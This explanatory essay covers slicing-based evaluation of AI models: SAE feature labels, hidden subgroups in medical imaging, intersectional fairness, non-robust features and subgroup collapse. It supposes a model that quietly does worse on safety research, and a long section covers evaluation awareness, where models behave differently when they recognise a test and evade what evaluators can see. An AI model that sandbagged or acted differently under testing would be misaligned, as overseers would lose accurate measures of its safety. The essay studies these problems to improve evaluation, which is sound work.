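A feature's label can predict activation with 84% accuracy and still be far too inaccurate for building slices. Suppose that accuracy holds both for texts that activate the feature and for texts that don't, and that 1% of texts activate it. Among 10,000 texts, 84 of the 100 that activate the feature will fit the label, but so will 1,584 that don't activate it. Only about 5% of the texts that fit the label belong to the slice. An evaluator who writes new questions from the label may therefore test something quite different from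 the feature that was linked to a weakness. It is safer to run each new question through the model and check that it activates the feature.

Some labels are also too vague to use. On SWE-Bench, two of the features on which Qwen3-4B did worst are labeled "truth" and "prepositions", neither of which helps a developer improve a programming model. Other labels describe the wording of typical examples rather than their meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) proposes checking for this by translating or rewording a sentence that activates the feature and seeing whether the feature is still active.

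A high label score doesn't show that the features reflect what the model has learned. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which labels for random features scored as well as labels for features from trained SAEs.

Evaluators can't easily avoid these problems by choosing a better SAE, because the tests for comparing SAEs are unreliable. Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite, and argues that two of them, which measure the effect of switching features off, should not be used at all. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One of the two also ranked an artificial SAE with perfect features below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. The most reliable measure, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognize known concepts in 113 datasets, still distinguished poorly between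 similar SAEs.

### Agreement by theme

Bohacek and colleagues anticipated the objection that different SAEs give different features. They reanalysed Llama's scores using Gemma's activations and SAE, and found the same themes. For example, Llama's SAE had a weak feature labelled "Explaining time requirements and duration", and Gemma's had one labelled "Dates and numeric sequences". They say the results agree by theme, not feature by feature, and that this is enough for a tool meant to suggest gaps for people to investigate.

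That is a fair reply when the goal is to generate ideas. If both SAEs point to trouble with time, a team can write new questions about time and no longer needs the features. But the reply is not enough for a regulator who wants the same slice in every audit, or for a developer tracking a weakness across model versions.

The evidence for agreement is also weaker than it seems. With 65,000 labels for one SAE and 16,000 for the other, a reader can find a plausible match for almost any label. One published pair matches "The assistant explains how it processes and handles information" with "Phrases related to instructions or operational processes", which share little beyond the word "processes". A stricter test would have people match the weakest features of one SAE to the weakest features of the other, and then to randomly chosen features, without knowing which were which.

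The agreement, if real, also weakens the case for using internal features. Bohacek and colleagues chose an SAE over an ordinary text embedding because they wanted axes that reflect what the tested model represents. If features that reflect what Gemma represents reveal the same weaknesses in Llama, the themes may come from the questions rather than from anything inside Llama, and a good text embedding might find them just as well. Running the same analysis with such an embedding would settle this with fairly little effort.

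## What do human categories miss for safety?

Internal features are hard to name and reproduce, so they are worth using only if named concepts miss failures that matter. Named concepts do miss some. In the simplest cases, specialists know the concept well but nobody has recorded it in the test data.

### Subgroups hidden inside a label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes on collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which test scans showed a drain. The network's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there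 was a drain and 60% if there wasn't.

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly measures performance on patients doctors had already treated. A detector would be most useful for the other 20%, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The gap in scores between the two groups doesn't prove that the network looks for drains, since untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see.

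A model can also do badly on a subgroup because its cases are rare or subtle. A hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of one uncommon type and 90.0% of the subtle ones. The last figure is rough because there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the detector missed about four.

Poor labels can also cause a gap. A network that sorted X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. The original labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap matters little to patients, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

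They compare three ways to find such subgroups. Specialists can list the subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. Specialists can also read the errors, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a pattern, especially a rare one. The third way is to cluster the network's activations and look for clusters with many errors. Clustering worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. It failed for metal implants in the bone X-rays, where the shares were 29% and 26%.

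This problem extends beyond old datasets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that failures in medical imaging don't always match the categories in the patient records developers have. Still, "no chest drain" is an ordinary human category. Once somebody had noticed it, a radiologist could label it and any hospital could understand the result.

### Groups defined by several attributes at once

Labelling more attributes multiplies the number of combinations on which a model may fail. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each can be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 combinations after leaving out the one that ignores all ten.

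*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how a model can look fair on each attribute separately while being as unfair as possible on combinations of them. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model approves only the Black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or white men.

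| Approved | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and then gender sees 50% every time. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets for single attributes but left large gaps for combinations of attributes.

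The obvious remedy is to demand fairness for every group, but that is impossible. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a class of functions *G*, such as all conjunctions of the protected attributes, and require fairness only for the groups that those functions can pick out. For each function *g*,

(share of people in group *g*) × (difference between the group's approval rate and everyone's) ≤ γ,

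where γ is the unfairness that the auditor will tolerate. The first factor keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly chance, from dominating the audit.

Checking one group is easy, but there may be too many to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that breaks the rule is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding a good predictor in a class when none fits the data perfectly. No known method is guaranteed to do this quickly in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do it well in practice. The auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the second model succeeds, the pattern it has learned defines a group that the first model treats differently.

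They tested this on records of 1,994 US communities, with a model that predicts which ones are in the top 30% for violent crime. The protected attributes were 18 measurements related to race, and a group was any set of communities whose weighted sum of these measurements exceeded a cut-off. In each round, the auditor looked for the group whose false alarm rate differed most from the average, taking group size into account, and the model was penalized for that difference. The resulting models ranged from a 12% error rate with an unfairness of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with almost no unfairness. For comparison, always predicting low crime gives a 30% error rate.

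Even with an unfairness of 0.025, a group's false-alarm rate can be far from the average. It can differ by as much as 25 percentage points if the group's low-crime communities make up 10% of all communities, and by any amount if they make up 2%. The results also come from the communities that the model trained on, so they show that the method can find and reduce unfairness, but not that the improvement would hold elsewhere.

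*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated for a group if its probabilities are right on average. For example, among the people in the group to whom it gives a 40% chance of repaying a loan, about 40% should repay. But a model can pass this test while ignoring differences within the group. Suppose 1,000 people live in a poor district, and 400 of them would repay. A bank that gives everyone there a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated for the district. Yet if 350 of the 500 people with steady jobs would repay, compared with 50 of the other 500, the bank greatly overestimates the risk of lending to people with steady jobs.

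Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration for every group in a large collection *C*. For every group *S* in *C* and every predicted probability *v*,

|*v* − (average true probability among members of *S* who received the prediction *v*)| ≤ α,

except that the full definition allows for errors on a small part of each group. *C* might contain every group that a small decision tree or a conjunction of four attributes can pick out. If it contains "lives in the district and has a steady job", the bank has to correct its predictions for those people. The learning algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value for which the average is wrong by more than α, shifts those predictions towards the true average, and repeats until it finds no more.

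These corrections can start from any existing model and don't make it less accurate overall. In the simplest version of the proof, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups in *C*) / (α⁶ × γ⁶),

where γ now stands for the smallest share of the population that a protected group can have. Going from the 20 groups that ten single attributes define to all 59,048 conjunctions multiplies this number by less than four. Halving γ multiplies it by 64, so as with ordinary slices, small groups cost much more than long lists.

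A model can fail by the standard in Kearns and colleagues' experiment and still satisfy multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, as forecast. But if the forecaster had to answer yes or no, every sunny day in the first city would be a false alarm, while the second city would have none. An audit of false alarms would find a huge gap between the cities even though the forecaster had made the best use of the information available. An evaluator who finds such a gap should therefore check whether the outcome is more common in one group.

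Multicalibration comes closer than ordinary slicing to protecting groups that nobody has thought of, because the groups in *C* don't need names and can be defined by any rule in the chosen class that uses the available data. But if a hospital's records don't mention chest drains, no combination of the recorded attributes is certain to pick out the patients without a drain, so the rules would have to use the X-ray itself.

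### Patterns people cannot see

Some information in a picture is useful to a model but invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied this information using adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. They argued that the changes often alter patterns that do help to predict the correct class, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the models.

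They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to notice:

average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

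A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. "Has pointed ears" is probably robust, because a tiny change to the pixels doesn't remove the ears.

Their main experiment tested whether a model can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly so that an ordinary classifier sees a cat. People still see a dog.
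3. Label the picture "cat". Do this for the whole training set, so that to a person nearly every label looks wrong.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, the new class was random. In the other, it depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". Anything visible in the second version's pictures teaches the classifier the wrong answer. The table gives percent accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

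| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The classifier scored over 40% after training on pictures whose visible content pointed to the wrong class, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about cats.

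Gabriel Goh, one of several researchers who replied, showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the changes in the random version also add a little visible information about the new class, which can slightly improve a classifier's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the second version controls for this, because its visible information is misleading. This makes the second version's 43.7% a more convincing result than the random version's 63.3%.

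*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a visible, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that a classifier trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one model but not others and contain nothing a new model can learn from. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled out such cases. So adversarial examples can exploit either real patterns in the data or faults in a particular model.

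It is also unclear how invisible the patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people shown two kinds of adversarial example guessed the machine's label well above chance. People may miss a pattern because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because the pattern consists of fine detail spread over the whole picture.

The experiment shows that models can use attributes that no list of concepts would include, but it doesn't show that a model's errors on ordinary inputs cluster along those attributes. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) came closer to testing this in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They used the Fourier transform to split each X-ray into patterns ranging from broad areas of light and dark to very fine detail, then built a profile of the X-ray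 from the average strength at each level of detail. They clustered the profiles by shape, without using the model's errors, and put every cluster of fewer than 10 X-rays into one group of outliers.

Halimi and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from one hospital and tested it on X-rays from others. In a test set from the US National Institutes of Health, its AUROC for fluid around the lungs was 0.645 on the outliers. When they sliced the same images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray, the lowest AUROC was 0.824. A hospital that checked only those categories would have missed the low score on the outliers. They also report that visible or demographic differences don't readily explain the gaps between their groups.

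This is promising, but the comparison covers one disease in one test set, and the drop there was among the three largest of nine combinations. The outliers scored below average in seven of the nine and above average in two. A group made of tiny clusters may also be small, which would make its score unreliable. On new X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the outliers scored about as well as the rest. The method may therefore mainly detect images from unfamiliar equipment or processing, and people could record the make of scanner as a category.

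### Attributes nobody thinks to test

People can also miss an attribute that is easy to see and describe. Suppose a company uses a model for research, and the model does worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the instructions describe the work as safety research, and 16% when they describe it as research on making models more capable.

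An evaluator using the usual categories would probably miss this gap. With equal numbers of both framings, the average would be 13%, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Slicing by programming language or difficulty wouldn't help either, because the matched tasks differ only in their stated purpose. A benchmark like AILuminate, whose hazard categories concern harmful answers to users, doesn't measure the quality of research work.

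General safety tests might not reveal it either. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That result doesn't measure the quality of the model's research, since a model can respect its restrictions and still do poor work.

Anyone who suspected the gap could name the attribute in a few words and write both versions of each task. Human concepts are therefore adequate for the test, but someone has to suspect the gap first, perhaps from reading the model's work. The matched design would also make the result stronger than an ordinary error gap, because only the framing changes and the coding work stays the same. It still wouldn't explain the behaviour, since the safety framing might confuse the model, for example, or the model might be holding back.

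### When the whole test set looks like a test

An evaluator can compare two framings of a task by including both in a test set. Comparing tests with real use is much harder. Slicing may not help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. This recognition, whether stated or only internal, is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model writes unsafe code for 1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. An evaluator gives it 1,000 requests, all of which it classifies as tests, and about 10 of the answers are unsafe. The evaluator can slice these results by programming language, difficulty or any feature inside the model, but no slice, however precisely measured, can reveal the 10% rate, because the data contains no requests that the model classified as real. Similarly, a test set without snow wouldn't reveal the stop-sign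 detector's problem with snow.

Now suppose the model treats 50 of the 1,000 requests as real. About five of its answers to those 50 will be unsafe, along with nine or ten of its answers to the other 950. The data now contain evidence that the model is less safe when it treats a request as real, but the evaluator can use that evidence only by identifying those 50 requests. Evaluators usually do this by looking for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning.

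That method seems to be getting less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests. But the question may prompt the recognition, so the 45.5% doesn't show how often the model noticed during the interaction.

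In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models using a probe, a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. They built it by comparing the activations for sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each model's best layer, the probe distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But another language model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the benchmark.

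This suggests that models represent tests more often than they mention them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Picking the best of many layers tends to inflate the probe's score. The probe's values also hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, mostly no better than those for random directions.

The most serious objection is that the probe may detect the format of the prompts. Benchmark questions tend to be tidier and more complete than real chats, so a probe can tell them apart without representing anything about a test. Researchers need prompts of all four kinds in this table to determine whether the probe detects a test or only the format.

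| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An exam question used to grade the model | A chatty request written to grade the model |
| Real use | An exam question pasted in by a student | A student asking for help in their own words |

A detector that looks only at format will seem perfect on a test set that has only the top left and bottom right kinds, but it will do no better than chance on one that has all four kinds in equal numbers.

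Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 5,733 prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first had 37 open models judge whether ordinary chat transcripts came from a test. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so both had been judging mainly by format.

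The same problem affects probes. According to Nayan and colleagues, a 2026 study by Devbunova found that probes trained on benchmark questions and chats mostly track format, but that probes trained on all four kinds of prompt also detect purpose. Nayan and colleagues' own probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 when the prompts were reworded, while the models' answers about whether they were being tested fell below chance. The probes therefore don't depend on exact wording, but they may still rely on features that survive rewording, such as multiple-choice options.

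Stronger models may depend less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models classify prompts and explain their decisions. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited the format or artificial details, such as made-up websites, in over 90% of their reasoning. For models with around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and most of the rest concerned the prompt's purpose or a remembered benchmark. The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and today's leading models are far larger. But if the trend continues, the format objection will apply less and less to the strongest models.

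Donnelly and colleagues tried to test detection methods against a known answer. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, with no mention of tests in its reasoning. Neither ten probes nor two newer methods could reliably predict the sign from the model's activations. One of the newer methods translates activations into words, and the other has a copy of the model answer questions about them.

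That is discouraging, but the sign is an imperfect label. When the instructions identified the model as one that uses the sign, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, but only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It also appeared on 14.8% of real chats. The model may have learned to mark things that look like exam questions. If so, a method that detects recognition of safety tests would score badly against this label even if it worked.

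Evaluation awareness may make a test score overstate or understate a model's safety in use, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

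These doubts already affect the assessment of leading models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the true rate of recognition may be higher because Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what its tests could show. Apollo could still slice its results by topic or type of harm, but in every slice the model may have known it was being tested.

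## What do a model's own features miss for safety?

Evaluators use internal features to find failures that people wouldn't think to look for. But a model can fail on a group of inputs because it doesn't distinguish them from other inputs, and in that case its features can't identify the group.

The argument is short. An internal slicing function sees only the activations *h*(*x*), not the input itself. So if two inputs have the same activations, every such function ψ treats them alike:

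if *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′), then ψ(*h*(*x*)) = ψ(*h*(*x*′)).

This holds whether ψ reads one neuron, a probe or an SAE feature. The model also gives both inputs the same answer, because it computes its answer from those activations. If the correct answers are the same too, the model is right about both or wrong about both, so there is no gap. The argument matters when the correct answers differ, because the model must then be wrong about at least one input.

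### Two skin conditions that a classifier merges

Suppose a classifier labels photos by skin condition. Its labels include eczema and early skin lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. The classifier produces the same activations for every photo of either condition and outputs "eczema" each time. The test set has 1,000 photos.

| Slice | Photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
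| All photos | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Narrowest internal slice that contains the lymphomas | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Eczema | 190 | 0 | 0% |
| Lymphoma | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Any internal slice that contains the lymphomas must also contain the eczema. The narrowest such slice has a lower error rate than the whole test set, so the classifier's worst failure is inside a slice where it seems to perform well.

An evaluator whose labels distinguish the two conditions can still find the failure by combining those labels with the model's features, as GEORGE does when it clusters each class separately. But this works only on labelled photos. If a clinic used the classifier's activations to flag new patients who may have lymphoma, it would also flag everyone with eczema.

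The problem is worse if the labels also merge the conditions. If the doctors who labelled the test set saw only the photos, they may have called all 200 cases eczema. The classifier then scores 100% on them, and no method of slicing will find an error. Someone has to separate the conditions using outside information, such as biopsy results.

### Are activations ever exactly the same?

For language models, almost never. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Their proof covers standard decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time, and has three steps:

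1. The squared distance between the activations for two prompts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of parameter values.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have no chance of landing in the thin set.
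3. A step of ordinary training can't squeeze a spread-out range of possible parameters into that set, so the prompts stay separate.

Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations at every position by trying candidate tokens until one matched. The proof doesn't cover models with rounded parameters, models with activation functions that aren't smooth, or image classifiers.

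So the argument in its strict form rarely applies to text. But the proof also holds for an untrained model with random parameters, so different activations don't show that a model has learned the difference between two groups. Evaluators also use simple slicing functions, usually a cut-off along one direction, which work only when the groups are well separated.

Suppose the activations of the two skin conditions are normally distributed along the best available direction, each with standard deviation σ, and their averages are δ apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages puts a share Φ(δ / 2σ) of each group on the correct side, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If δ is 3σ, that share is 93%, and the slice on the lymphoma side has an error rate of about 42%. If δ is 0.1σ, the share is 52% and the error rate is 5.4%, barely above the 5% for the merged group. The activations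 differ in both cases, but an evaluator would notice the higher error rate only in the first.

The strict form does apply to text when the prompts are identical. A 13-year-old and an adult may type the same question about dieting, and a good answer for one may harm the other. If the model receives only the question, no feature can separate the two users, so an evaluator can slice by age only if somebody has recorded it.

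### When do subgroups survive training?

A phenomenon called neural collapse suggests that training might erase subgroups altogether. If developers keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right, the activations before the output tend to contract towards a single point for each class. Researchers measure this with

NC₁ = (1 / *C*) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where *C* is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how activations vary within a class, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary, and ⁺ marks a matrix's pseudo-inverse. A value near zero means that the variation within classes is tiny compared with the differences between them.

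Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the remaining variation contains subgroups. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five merged labels. Early in training, the network's activations formed ten clusters. These later contracted into five, as neural collapse predicts, but each still consisted of two small clusters that matched the original classes.

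To measure how much had survived, they clustered the activations within each merged class and used the clusters as labels for a simple classifier. It identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on new pictures, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The separation was still present after 1,000 passes through the training data. Slicing therefore depends on how far apart two subgroups are relative to the spread within each, so it can work even when the absolute distance is very small.

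This is encouraging, but airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart, and the subgroups inside a real label usually resemble each other. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups of five related classes. In the group of common vehicles, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles, although it separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subgroups separated much better. These observations come from looking at plots of a few groups, so they don't show how often similar subgroups merge. They are still worrying for safety, because we would expect a network to fail to separate a dangerous condition from a harmless one that resembles it.

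The result also depends on the network and its training settings. ResNet and DenseNet, two common designs, kept the original classes of CIFAR-10 separate, but VGG, an older design, did not. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a particular model keeps subgroups separate.

Some training methods encourage collapse more strongly. Supervised contrastive learning directly pulls together the embeddings of examples with the same label. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) describes a network trained this way with the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 as labels. As training continued, a simple classifier on its embeddings first got better at distinguishing the 100 original classes, then got worse. The network had learned the subgroups and then lost them, so a developer might still find them in saved earlier versions.

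Developers can also train a model to keep subgroups apart. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) adds a term to the contrastive loss that spreads out the examples within each class. It also describes a test called coarse-to-fine transfer, which measures how well an embedding trained on broad classes distinguishes the subclasses inside them. Evaluators could run this test before relying on a model's features. In the skin example, they would collect photos with biopsy results and check whether a simple classifier trained on the model's activations can separate lymphoma from eczema. The test requires labels for the subgroup, so it only covers conditions the evaluators have already thought of.

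### Earlier layers and other models

One reply to the argument is that evaluators can use layers before the last. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so any distinction present in a late layer must also have been present earlier, but later layers can lose distinctions that earlier ones contain. A classifier that merges lymphoma and eczema in its last layer may still represent slight differences in colour or texture in its early layers.

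The reply is correct, but it helps less than it seems to. Early activations mostly describe small details of a picture, and the relevant difference may be spread over thousands of activations. In the extreme case, the evaluator can search the pixels, which contain everything the network could use, but finding lymphoma there means building a better classifier. Trying every layer also raises the risk of false alarms.

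Another model's embedding is often a better option than the tested model's own features. *LAVA* (2022), which presents a method for learning from few labels, gives examples of what a network trained on a fixed set of classes can lose. Such a network placed a picture of a bench among oxcarts and an orange among robins, while the embedding learned with LAVA placed both near plausible neighbours. The examples are hand-picked, but they agree with Sohoni and colleagues' finding that BiT's embedding isolated blond men far better than the tested model's own activations did.

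But the other model may have the same blind spot. If it learned from photos in which doctors had labelled early lymphomas as eczema, its training did little to teach it to separate the two conditions.

### Harms and duties are stated in human terms

Even when a model's features separate a vulnerable group, a safety rule can rarely refer to those features. Companies need to be able to follow a rule before they have trained the model. Buyers and the people affected also need to be able to check whether the rule applies to them. For example, a patient can check whether a rule about people with lymphoma applies to her, but not a rule about people whose photos activate unit 1,204.

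The European Union's AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation must include the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" for whom the system is intended. According to the Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for users must also describe performance for such groups "when appropriate", and the information must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible". An error rate for an unnamed feature would probably meet neither requirement.

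The Act does not list the groups to test or set a maximum error gap, so developers have considerable freedom. But the instructions must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. If a developer discovers through an internal feature that its system fails on certain photos, that failure is known, and the developer must describe it in words a hospital can understand.

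The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review gives hiring, education, credit and law enforcement as examples of the first kind, and medical devices as an example of the second. The same regulation lets more companies and users process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Evaluators need such data to slice results by ethnicity and compare error rates.

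In the United States, the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises makers of medical devices to collect evidence on whether a device similarly benefits all relevant demographic groups, such as those defined by race, ethnicity, sex or age. Its recommendations are not binding. The agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include guidance on AI, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

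There is little published evidence even for these familiar groups. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and little subgroup analysis. Many manufacturers could therefore learn more by testing the obvious human categories than by searching for new ones.

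Rules for automated driving describe conditions instead of people. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated system to drive. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must describe this domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. A related UN regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave notice that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

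An operational design domain works only if people can recognize its conditions from outside the vehicle. If the stop-sign detector fails in snow, the manufacturer can exclude snow, the operator can check the forecast, and an inspector can find out whether a car crashed in snow. A manufacturer could also program a car to slow down whenever unit 1,204 is active, which might well prevent accidents. But the operator couldn't plan around that condition, and the inspector would need the car's records and the right version of its software to verify it.

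### Comparing one model with another

The software version matters because features are specific to one model. Unit numbers are arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 1,204 and 7 in a network, together with all their connections, the network's answers stay the same, but unit 1,204 now responds to whatever unit 7 did. Two models trained separately may also divide up their inputs differently, so a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other.

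This makes it hard to tell whether an update has fixed a weakness. The developer could keep the photos from the old slice and run the new version on them, but that comparison favours the new version. Suppose each version of the stop-sign detector gets 10% of photos wrong, and their errors are unrelated. A search of the first version's errors returns a slice of 50 photos, 20 of which that version got wrong. The second version will get about five of the 50 wrong. The error rate on the slice falls from 40% to about 10%, although the new detector is no better than the old one and has its own weak slice among other photos.

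A fairer method is to keep the old model, use its feature to select a slice of new photos, and run both versions on that slice, so that neither version's errors influence which photos are in it. This works for a company that keeps its old models, but a regulator comparing rival companies would have to pick one company's model to define the slices for everyone, and that company would have to share it. The choice could also be unfair, because the slices would include the groups that this model distinguishes and leave out those it merges.

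People can serve as a baseline on such a slice, since anyone can say whether the same photos contain a stop sign. But the evaluator can't find the feature's counterpart in people without something like the odd-one-out task, and even good matches can mislead, as Mahner and colleagues found. Named concepts avoid most of these problems, because an evaluator can test twenty companies' models and a group of drivers on photos with snow without asking any company to reveal its model's activations.

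### Would a shared dictionary help?

Researchers can try to give two models common features by training one sparse autoencoder on both. If *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations of models A and B for the same input, then

*z* = σ(*W*_A *h*_A + *W*_B *h*_B + *b*),

*ĥ*_A = *V*_A *z* + *d*_A and *ĥ*_B = *V*_B *z* + *d*_B.

Training adjusts the dictionary to rebuild both sets of activations from the same short list of active features, *z*. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. If its direction in B is close to zero, only A represents that feature.

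This solves the numbering problem and can also help with merged groups. Suppose model A merges lymphoma and eczema but model B separates them. The dictionary may then contain a lymphoma feature that comes from B's activations. Slicing by that feature would isolate the ten lymphoma photos and show that A gets all of them wrong. However, B's own embedding could also isolate those photos. If both models merge the two conditions, the shared dictionary can't separate them either.

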